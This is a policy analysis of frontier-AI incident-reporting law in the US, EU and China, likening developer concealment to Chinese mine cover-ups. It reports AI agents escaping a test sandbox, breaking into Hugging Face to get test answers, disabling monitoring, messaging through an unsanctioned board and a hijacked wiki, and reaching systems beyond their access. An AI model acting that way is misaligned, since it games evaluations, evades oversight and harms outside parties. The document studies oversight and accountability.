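The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The model must also do one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

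Developers have to report a critical safety incident, which means one of these:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or copies them, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

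New York and Illinois use the same definition. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that everything on this list except deception requires actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report a critical safety incident. It also wouldn't have to report a model that copied itself to an outside server, as long as the model deceived nobody and caused no injury. Chinese mines have a broader reporting duty, since the lowest accident tier includes accidents without deaths.

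Deception is therefore the only heading that covers a near miss, and it applies only when several conditions are all met. Arnold and Llerena object that governments need reports to find out whether an incident involved deception or showed a higher risk, so the duty to report shouldn't depend on the answer. On their reading, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, arguably had no duty to report in July 2026, when its agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They would instead have companies report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced skill in biology or hacking, and security failures.

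The narrow definition does have the advantage of limiting the number of reports. Models often cheat in tests, and an agency that received a report each time could easily miss the serious ones. Arnold and Llerena respond that companies could group minor events into periodic reports.

SB 53 uses a second, slightly wider definition to protect whistleblowers. Under it, a theft of weights counts if it damages property, and the model doesn't have to be a frontier model. Employees whose job is to manage these risks can take certain concerns to the state's attorney general or federal authorities, and the company may not retaliate. The company's own duty to report still follows the narrower definition.

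### When the clock starts

A Californian developer has 15 days from "discovering" a safety incident to report it. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the state's law in March 2026. It brought some key definitions into line with California's but kept a much shorter deadline (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses only the second of these starting points. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

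When the reporting deadline starts may matter more than how many hours it allows. Suppose engineers see on a Monday that a model has disabled its own monitoring, and the company's lawyers take three weeks to conclude that this was a critical safety incident. In Illinois, the 72 hours could have run out that Thursday if what the engineers saw was enough for a reasonable belief. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the lawyers reached their conclusion. New York's act supports either answer because it joins its two starting points with "or" and doesn't specify which applies first.

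The report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a brief plain description. The California and New York forms also cover whether the company was using the model internally. The reports are exempt from public records laws. California will publish only anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. Outsiders may therefore learn that some developer had an incident without learning which one.

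Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but the penalties in California and New York apply only to large developers. A developer with $400 million in revenue could train a model above the computing threshold, hide an incident and face no fine under either law. For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of yearly revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty in California, and the same is true in Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

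### The people American laws mention

New York requires a large developer to file a statement every two years that lists its main owners and three contact people, and the developer pays $1,000 for each day that the statement is missing or remains false. The main contact receives questions from the government, but the act doesn't hold any of the three responsible for safety. It also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or company may be responsible for a harm.

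Illinois law comes closer to addressing who is in charge. Illinois was the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Each company chooses who is responsible for carrying out the rules, but the auditor has to assess, among other things, the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" in that role. A company that gave the job to someone junior, without the authority to delay a release, could expect criticism in the audit report, which it has to publish in redacted form.

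In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, including a "kill switch" from a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The reasons given in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) include apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products and cases of AI agents working together to defeat companies' security. Earlier that month, Newsom had signed a law on certifying independent organisations to review AI models for safety risks.

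In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that by early December Newsom was planning another order, to help agencies prepare to carry out AI safety laws that the Legislature had not yet passed. Mandatory standards would replace some of the duties that companies now write for themselves, but they could still place duties only on the company.

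### Responsibility inside the firm in Europe

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These companies must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

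The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A single death qualifies, whether or not the model deceived its developer or escaped control. A recruitment system that unlawfully discriminated against women could also qualify, even if nobody was injured.

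Like most of the American list, the Act's definition covers an incident only after harm has occurred. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in 2025, goes a little further. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report the other kinds of harm. Cybersecurity breaches include theft of model weights and a model copying out its own weights, so a theft that California's definition leaves out because nobody was hurt would be reportable under the code.

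The code also asks signatories to decide who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. A board committee might oversee how the company manages the risk, while executives own it. Someone such as a chief risk officer supports and monitors the work, and someone such as the head of internal audit checks it. The company must give all of them enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs. It describes these arrangements in the safety framework that it shares with the AI Office.

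These people still answer to their employer. If the executive responsible for the risk ignores a warning, the Commission can fine the company, but the Act gives it no power to fine the executive. The fines are at least large enough to get a board's attention. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Act's timetable allowed the Commission to impose such fines from August 2026.

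International commitments are weaker than these laws. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

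### Fines on individuals in China

China can fine individuals under its Cybersecurity Law. An amendment in force since 1 January 2026 added an article on AI that commits the state to supporting research, improving ethics rules and strengthening risk monitoring, but the article doesn't hold anyone responsible for an accident. The personal fines are for breaching older duties on network operators, a group that includes practically every company offering an online service.

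An operator that neglects its security duties, including the duty to report incidents, first receives a warning and an order to fix the problem. If it refuses, or if the neglect has already harmed network security, the regulator also fines each manager or employee directly responsible 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The range rises to 50,000–200,000 yuan after a large data leak or similar damage, and to 200,000–1 million yuan if critical infrastructure loses its main functions.

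These fines, like those on mine bosses, depend on how serious the consequences were, but the two laws differ on who is fined. The Work Safety Law specifies in advance that the head of the company is responsible. The Cybersecurity Law lets the regulator decide afterwards who was directly responsible, which allows a chief executive to hope that the regulator will choose an engineer instead.

The reporting duties come from measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, brought into force in November 2025. The measures sort incidents into four tiers and, as with work accidents, meeting one threshold is enough to move an incident to a higher tier, according to Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* (2025). An incident leaves the lowest tier if it leaks the personal information of more than a million people, causes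 a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan, or interrupts critical infrastructure for more than ten minutes. It reaches the top tier if it leaks the personal information of more than 100 million people or causes a direct loss of more than 100 million yuan.

Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report, government bodies two, and everyone else four. Officials who are told of an incident in the top two tiers must notify the national authorities within 30 minutes or an hour, depending on who is told. The deadlines are about as short as those for mine accidents, although understanding a computer intrusion takes much longer than noticing an explosion. Operators may therefore send a preliminary report and fill in the details later.

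Lawyers disagree about whether operators have to report incidents in the lowest tier. Latham & Watkins thinks they do. CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) describes a procedure in which the operator first grades the incident and must report it only if it is above the lowest tier. CMS's reading is probably right, because it explains why the operator grades an incident before reporting it. Under that reading, companies also have a reason to grade incidents too low. If an AI agent leaked the records of about a million people, a company that counted 990,000 might not have to report it.

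The measures set no fines of their own and rely on those in other laws. But they call for severe penalties on operators and responsible individuals if late, missing or false reports lead to major harm, and allow lenient treatment for those who took reasonable precautions and reported promptly. The operator must also submit a summary of the cause, lessons learned and accountability within 30 days of closing an incident, so the people explaining the cause may be describing their own mistakes.

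Many AI incidents would fall outside these rules. The measures cover events that harm networks, information systems or data and have a negative effect on the state, society or the economy. An agent that deleted a hospital's records would probably qualify, but a chatbot that taught someone to grow a dangerous virus would not, because no network, system or data was harmed. The duty to report also seems to fall on the operator whose systems are affected. If a developer's agent broke into another company's servers, the developer might be able to leave the report to that company.

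### Whether officials' careers depend on AI safety

China has no national rule yet that ties officials' evaluations to AI safety. It has no equivalent of a death ceiling for AI incidents, and no published rule bars a mayor from promotion because a local company released a dangerous model.

The nearest equivalent is a set of Party rules on cybersecurity, which the General Office of the Party's Central Committee issued in 2017 and made public in 2021. They make each Party committee responsible for cybersecurity in the area or institution it leads. The committee's top leader is the first person responsible, and the member in charge of cybersecurity is directly responsible. Superiors must hold leaders to account after certain events, including a large leak of personal data or the concealment of a cybersecurity incident. Committees must also assess how well the responsibility system works, and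 the departments that manage cadres use the results when evaluating leaders.

Under these rules, an AI incident could damage an official's career if it was also a cybersecurity incident. The rules don't cover a model that helps someone plan a poisoning, or one that deceives its developer during testing. They also set no yearly limit on incidents, so an official has less reason to change the reported date of a particular incident from December to January, or to describe it as something else.

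Officials also use AI to answer the public's questions, draft documents and predict disasters. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued with the government's main planning agency, tell departments to set out the safety duties of everyone who handles data, trains models or applies them. Departments also have to keep logs, audit them regularly, and report safety incidents under existing regulations. The guidelines suggest that county governments use the models of the government above them instead of building their own, and warn against "digital formalism", such as forcing staff to use AI tools. But they don't name a responsible official or set a penalty, and they ask for evaluations only of AI systems and their results.

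### The project leader's duty

China's AI ethics rules come closer to naming an individual in advance. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued them on 3 April 2026 (translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*). They cover research and development that may pose ethical risks in areas such as human dignity, public order, or life and health. The company or university has the main responsibility and must set up an ethics committee, but the person in charge of each project must apply to the committee for approval.

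The application includes a project plan, a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a signed promise to follow the ethical rules. The committee, which needs at least five members present, normally has 30 days to approve the project, reject it or ask for changes. It considers, among other things, whether people can control the system and whether its records are good enough to trace who did what. After approval, the project leader must watch for changes in the risks and report them promptly. The committee can suspend or stop the project.

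A project leader who finds that a model has become more dangerous must report it to the employer's own committee, or to an outside centre if one reviews the project instead, and can fulfil this duty without any regulator hearing about it. Projects on a special list, such as highly autonomous decision-making systems used where there are risks to safety or health, also need a review by experts organised by the authorities, and another if the risks change significantly. They may skip the expert review if they already need another government approval that covers ethics. The rules refer to other laws for penalties, so it isn't clear what penalty a project leader would face for keeping quiet.

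On 29 June 2026, a meeting of China's State Council chaired by Premier Li Qiang called for better rules on AI ethics, testing and certification. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) read this as a sign that the government was preparing to control the release of models. If it does, officials who approve a model will have to defend their decision when something goes wrong with it, which may make them less willing to hear about problems.

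### Proposals for criminal and personal liability

*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) argues that criminal law has a gap. American courts can hold a company responsible for crimes its employees commit at work for its benefit. But a crime usually requires a person with a guilty mind, so if an AI agent breaks into a server without anyone telling it to, there may be no employee's crime to attribute to the company.

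Slabe proposes a new corporate offence. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by law, and that the company had developed the system and deployed it, publicly or for its own use. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe bases the proposal on a British offence of failing to prevent fraud. Under that offence, once the prosecution shows that someone associated with a large organisation committed fraud for its benefit, the organisation must prove that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

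The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would instead treat an AI system's conduct as the conduct of the company that controls and benefits from it. Slabe objects that this ignores how careful the company was. Courts would also have to infer a guilty mind from a pattern of harmful behaviour, which may be hard to prove after a single incident. The scholar Gabriel Weil wants developers to pay for the damage their systems cause, even if they were careful. Slabe has some sympathy for this as a way to compensate victims, but thinks convicting careful companies of a crime would weaken the meaning of a conviction and discourage useful work.

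Under Slabe's proposal, harm would trigger a case, but the outcome would depend on conduct, much as in China's 2018 rules for local leaders. Companies would have the same reason as those leaders to keep records that protect themselves.

Slabe's offence would apply to companies, though a conviction could also damage their executives' careers. In some fields, American law already lets courts convict the executives themselves. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions of senior officers for violations by their staff in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975). Officers could be convicted even if they hadn't taken part or known what was happening, but they could argue in their defence that they had been powerless to prevent the violations. In Australia, where Slabe worked on workplace manslaughter laws as a policy adviser, officers can face up to 25 years in prison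 when negligence causes a death at work.

Slabe expects few convictions and hopes the threat will change how companies behave. But prosecutors would have to learn about the harm first, and the new offence wouldn't help them do so. Better reporting would have to come from other laws, such as the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that would require incident reports and independent audits.

Nie and Ji (2026), in *Source Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, want "ultimate accountability" to centre on the individuals who research and develop AI. A government would define the limits of each person's liability, link professional qualifications to accountability, and improve the rules on recovering compensation. Researchers would also have ethical duties throughout a project. They aim to match responsibility to risks that begin during development, such as biased algorithms, contaminated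 training data and models that nobody can explain. The argument is weaker for harm that begins later, for example when a customer gives a finished model access to a bank's payment system.

Much of the proposal's effect would depend on the link to qualifications. A mine boss can already be banned for life from running a company in the industry, and a similar penalty could end a researcher's career. But researchers generally don't need a licence to develop AI, so a government would probably have to introduce licences before it could revoke them.

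## Whether the Chinese pattern carries over to AI

Nothing in the arithmetic of a cover-up is specific to coal or to China. An AI developer in the position of a Chinese mine owner would face the same temptation. The argument that AI developers are in that position has four premises:

1. The duty-holder controls the information about incidents.
2. Reporting an incident costs the duty-holder more than they expect to lose by keeping quiet.
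3. The people who supervise the duty-holder also gain from silence.
4. The rules leave some places uncounted, and the duty-holder can move risk there.

The first two are enough to produce concealment. The third mostly affects how long concealment lasts, since the Lijiawa cover-up held for 85 days partly because county officials were complicit. The fourth leads to displacement, which doesn't require concealment. AI developers might therefore repeat China's concealment and displacement without a comparable fall in harm. It is too early to look for such a fall because nobody keeps a consistent count of AI incidents.

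### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test environment should have had no internet access, and some of the usual safeguards were switched off. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, the AI agents found a way out between 11 and 13 July, then broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, to get the answers to the test.

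Hugging Face caught the intruder and announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents behind the attack were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, and on a more capable prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release.

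Of the three state laws on frontier AI, only California's was in force at the time, and it probably didn't require a report. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may well have deceived OpenAI, but that it would be hard to show a materially higher catastrophic risk from an attack that hurt nobody and cost little money. California officials said the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch 2026) argues that the AI Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones.

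OpenAI also asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. In August METR reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August.

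On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company for misleading and endangering the public. The suit relies on a law against unfair business practices and on the law of public nuisance, rather than on the state's newer frontier AI law.

### Who knew what

A developer holds almost all the evidence about its own agents, including the logs, the models and the instructions it gave them. The European Digital SME Alliance pointed out that in the first weeks after the attack, almost everything the public knew about it came from the company responsible. But the victim, which had its own security team and records, announced the attack first.

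OpenAI may not have known about the attack before Hugging Face did. In its July announcement, OpenAI said its own security team had discovered the activity. But California Attorney General Bonta writes in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI claims to have learned of it days later from Hugging Face. Sources told Reuters much the same, according to ITPro. Perhaps the security team noticed something odd but didn't connect it to the attack until Hugging Face's announcement.

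An important difference from mining is that an AI developer can lose control of its agents without noticing, whereas a mine manager knows when miners have died. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had got out and were misusing other people's systems.

Detailed logs should make an AI incident easier to reconstruct than a roof fall, but they depend on the monitoring. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

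Outsiders also discovered the incident at RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. In September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim about the flaw. A European Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report on the incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 18 September).

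If the agents only downloaded public files, there was nothing to report. The researchers could see requests arriving at the registry, but the best evidence of what the agents were trying to do was in OpenAI's logs. Outsiders can often find out that something happened, but they need the developer to tell them what it was and how many times it has happened elsewhere.

The number of incidents is the clearest sign of the developer's advantage. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had made only 27 of these incidents public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the others were probably trivial, and no law may have required OpenAI to publish any of them. But Bonta also says the company refused to give details of all the incidents, and answered his subpoenas mainly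 with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The subpoenas gave his office a right to the information, so withholding it would be much closer to concealment than not publishing it.

One of the later discoveries involved a government health service. Bonta's complaint lists attacks on foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny blog, 2026) mentions access to a Medicare portal, apparently for Australia's public health insurance scheme, among the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. An intrusion like this can do harm without any visible sign, and patients whose records an agent has read may never find out unless the agency or the developer tells them.

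### What OpenAI paid for disclosing

The lawsuit uses OpenAI's own disclosures. Boone reports that Bonta cites the October report on disabled monitoring and a research report from a month later that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The complaint also treats the company's explanation that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face as evidence of "alarming gaps" in its monitoring. Each disclosure gave other developers and the public useful information but also made the case against OpenAI a little stronger.

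The suit doesn't depend entirely on them. Hugging Face had already made the July attack public and was looking for the culprit, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about it. Third parties found some of the other incidents, and Bonta's office obtained the figure of 80 during its own investigation.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general also asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, which could mean more lawsuits. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The request to Anthropic concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting stays almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information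 will face more scrutiny than those that don't.

Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer instead. The larger threats are that the court could order OpenAI to change how it develops models and to give up profits from the practices he calls unlawful.

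A developer's agent might instead escape a test, read a few files on somebody's server and leave no trace that the owner notices. If the incident falls outside the legal definitions, staying silent breaks no reporting law. If it falls inside them, the most California can fine a large developer is $1 million. Reporting it could lead to subpoenas, information requests and a mention in the next complaint. For an incident like this, reporting is probably worse for the developer than silence, even though nobody has set a target for it to miss.

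McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he writes that he expected companies to contribute to a shared record, but that after eight years this has not happened as he hoped. He thinks this is because a written account of a harm is what a plaintiff's lawyer wants to find, and courts can order companies to hand it over. The people who understand a failure best therefore have the strongest reason not to write it down. The legal risk to companies has grown since March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits waiting. This account is McGregor's impression from many conversations, and he has no count of the records that companies decided not to make.

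OpenAI has nevertheless disclosed more than the law clearly required. It published a technical report, let outsiders study the attack, and told the owners of several other online services that its agents had used exposed passwords to get into accounts on them. In two of those accounts the agents had only read data, so the owners might never have noticed. In September it announced a framework for reporting such behaviour faster and revealed more cases.

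Most of this happened after Hugging Face exposed the worst incident, when OpenAI was under heavy pressure to explain itself. Fortune (2026) described security researchers, executives and nearly everyone in the industry as wanting more. It is hard to know how much a developer would volunteer without that pressure, but one earlier case is not encouraging. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send each other messages. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders knew about this for weeks before they said anything publicly.

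Sources disagree on whether OpenAI reported the wiki hijacking to the AI Office. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says a Commission spokesperson confirmed the report, but Euractiv later wrote that the company had not reported the incident. The spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether it was late. Hennis thinks that if OpenAI did file a report, it may have done more than it had to, since the takeover of an abandoned website doesn't obviously meet the Act's definition of a serious incident.

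### The video that Cruise did not explain

The AI company Cruise, a driverless taxi subsidiary of General Motors, suffered serious consequences for withholding facts about a crash in 2023. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

Cruise staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department later said the video they showed ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated for Cruise, found that the staff had meant to play the whole video but had a poor internet connection, and that nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. More than 100 employees already knew about it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its early written reports to the federal road safety regulator.

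The department heard about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Eleven days later it suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers, and Cruise soon stopped driverless rides across the country. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. In December the company dismissed nine executives and laid off about a quarter of its staff.

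Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, including $1.5 million for the incomplete crash reports and $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors, in which the company admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the cover-up was not the only cause.

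Cruise's silence did it far more harm through the loss of its permits than through fines. The company needed the state's continuing permission to run driverless cars. A frontier developer needs no permit to train or test a model, so no American regulator could stop its business within weeks in the same way. Cruise also misjudged how long the secret would last. Two agencies were dealing with the same crash, and neither had anything to lose by telling the other.

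Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, among other things. If that is right, staff said as little as they could because they felt under attack, not because anyone had weighed the penalties. That can happen even at a company that would gain from being open.

### Supervisors with little to lose

Chinese county officials often helped to hide mine accidents because they would share the punishment. American and European officials would not share the punishment for an AI incident. Nobody scores Bonta or the AI Office on the number of incidents, and a prosecutor who exposes one gets credit. California's attorneys general often run for higher office, and a lawsuit against a famous company is more likely to help their campaigns than hurt them.

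Regulators in different places also have little reason to protect one another. If officials in California had wanted to ignore the Hugging Face attack, the AI Office would still have heard about it from OpenAI. This rivalry is looser than the one between Chinese provinces, but it has a similar effect, because an official who stays quiet can't count on others doing the same.

Officials can have milder reasons for silence. A state that collects a lot of tax from AI companies may not want to frighten them away, and a government that relies on a developer's models for its defence may prefer to deal with problems privately. Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws restrict what officials can share about companies' internal use of AI. Officials who obey such laws aren't covering anything up, but the warning may still not reach the people who need it.

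AI in China could be closer to the coal pattern. A mayor whose growth figures depend on a local AI company, much as the county at Lijiawa depended on coal, would lose from an incident and lose again if it were exposed. But the temptation to hide incidents is weaker because there is nothing like a death ceiling for AI.

The premise fits better inside companies. OpenAI reviewed the July attack with oversight from its board's Safety and Security Committee, which also oversees the safety practices that failed. Executives who approved a risky test have reason to call its failure minor. An employee who reports a problem to superiors may therefore meet the same obstacle as a mine engineer, at least until people outside the company learn of it.

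### Models that the rules do not reach

Some of the riskiest work in AI takes place before a model is on the market. Developers run hacking tests with safeguards off to find out the most a model can do, and the newest models are usually the most capable. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* says the EU's AI Act excludes research and testing carried out before a model goes on the market. It treats the model in the July attack as unreleased and finds no clear duty to report. But the attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling in Europe. The case for a duty would have been much weaker if only the unreleased model had been involved.

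This gap is not yet evidence of displacement. Developers tested models internally long before the Act existed, and there is no sign that OpenAI kept the prototype private to avoid a rule. The gap could still affect later choices. If releasing a model would bring new duties, and a company could earn nearly as much by using it for its own research, the rules would give the company a reason to keep the model internal, where its agents may run with fewer safeguards.

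Computing thresholds leave another gap, because a model can become dangerous without using enough computing to be covered. California counts the computing used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training, so a developer can't avoid the law by splitting the work into stages, though it can stay below the threshold by training more efficiently. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which rivalled leading American models when it came out in December 2024, with roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, according to the research group Epoch AI. That is about 3 percent of California's threshold and a third of the EU's. DeepSeek trained efficiently because it had few chips and wanted to save money, not to avoid these laws. But a developer just below a threshold has a small reason to stay there.

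Companies can also avoid bad findings by looking less carefully, as Arlen argued about corporate crime. If the law requires a report only when a risk assessment turns something up, a developer that tests a model for a day will probably have less to report than one that tests for a month. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule gives companies a reason to skip assessments or make them less rigorous unless it also sets a minimum standard. There is no public case of a frontier developer doing this deliberately, but it would be hard to prove, since a developer can always say it was short of time before a release.

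How a company classifies an event also matters. McGregor describes "incident analogues", such as bug reports, user complaints and notes of model flaws, which engineers collect without calling them harms. These can lead to real repairs, but they also let a company say truthfully that it has recorded few incidents. The EU's voluntary code treats near misses similarly. Hennis says they can require a company to reassess its safety framework, but the company does not have to report them.

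### Employers who decided a law was not about them

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law on software that scores or ranks people for jobs, but companies decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. Fines start at $500.

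The law applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule a human decision. An employer can therefore skip the audit by saying that its recruiters consider the score along with many other factors. Outsiders can't check this claim without seeing how the recruiters work.

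For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers surely used no such software. Others may have used it and concluded, sincerely or not, that the law didn't cover them. Neither the researchers nor a job applicant could tell these groups apart. When New York State's comptroller later reviewed the city's enforcement, auditors found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city had found one.

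Frontier developers have less room to do this with a computing threshold, because the number of operations is fairly easy to calculate. They have much more room with the definition of an incident. Deciding whether an agent used deception in a way that showed a materially higher risk takes about as much judgement as deciding whether a score substantially assisted a recruiter. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies currently decide how, when and what to report after their AI systems break out. The effects of a wrong decision may also be wider, since an employer's affects its own applicants but a developer's may deprive several governments of a warning.

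### Few firms and no bodies

China had thousands of coal mines, many of them remote. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and journalists, rivals and regulators watch all of them. This should make concealment harder, but it also makes a company that reports an incident stand out. OpenAI's spokesperson complained that California had singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. With so few companies, statistical tests for false figures would not help much. Fisman and Wang could find the break at the death ceiling because they had 248 yearly results for all deaths together, while five AI developers would produce only five a year.

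A free press makes a bigger difference. Reporters at Lijiawa took money to stay silent, but in Europe and America other reporters would probably have got the story anyway. Reuters and Euractiv both reported facts about OpenAI's incidents that the company had not announced.

Staff can talk too, and they have better options than a migrant miner. Current and former OpenAI employees have publicly warned about a catastrophic loss of control, and Bonta quotes them in his complaint. A skilled engineer who falls out with one developer can usually find work at another. But companies can buy silence. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the practice in 2024 after the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed it in Vox. Those shares could be worth far more than the payments that the Baiyun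 mine owner offered to bereaved families.

Victims outside the company are probably the strongest protection against concealment. Hugging Face had its own investigators and announced the attack before it knew who was responsible. Mine owners could approach grieving relatives one family at a time, but a developer may not know whom its agents have harmed until the victim complains. The two companies later cooperated, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a programme that offers its models for cyber defence. There is no evidence that this was in exchange for silence, and Hugging Face published a detailed account afterwards. Still, a smaller victim that depends on a developer's products might hesitate to complain.

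Incidents with no outside victim are the hardest to discover. Deaths make mine accidents hard to hide completely, because someone has to explain why miners are missing. Bonta's complaint describes agents that attacked OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator-level access to critical ones, and no other company had logs of the attack. When an agent takes over its developer's own computers, there may be nothing for outsiders to notice, even if the incident is a better warning of a future disaster than an attack on another organization's website.

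## Making a report cost less than concealment

Some AI incidents will come to light only if the developer reports them. Reporting protection, which lawyers also call a safe harbour, lowers or removes penalties for people who report promptly and honestly. It applies Kaplow and Shavell's idea that people who report should lose slightly less than they could expect to lose by keeping quiet.

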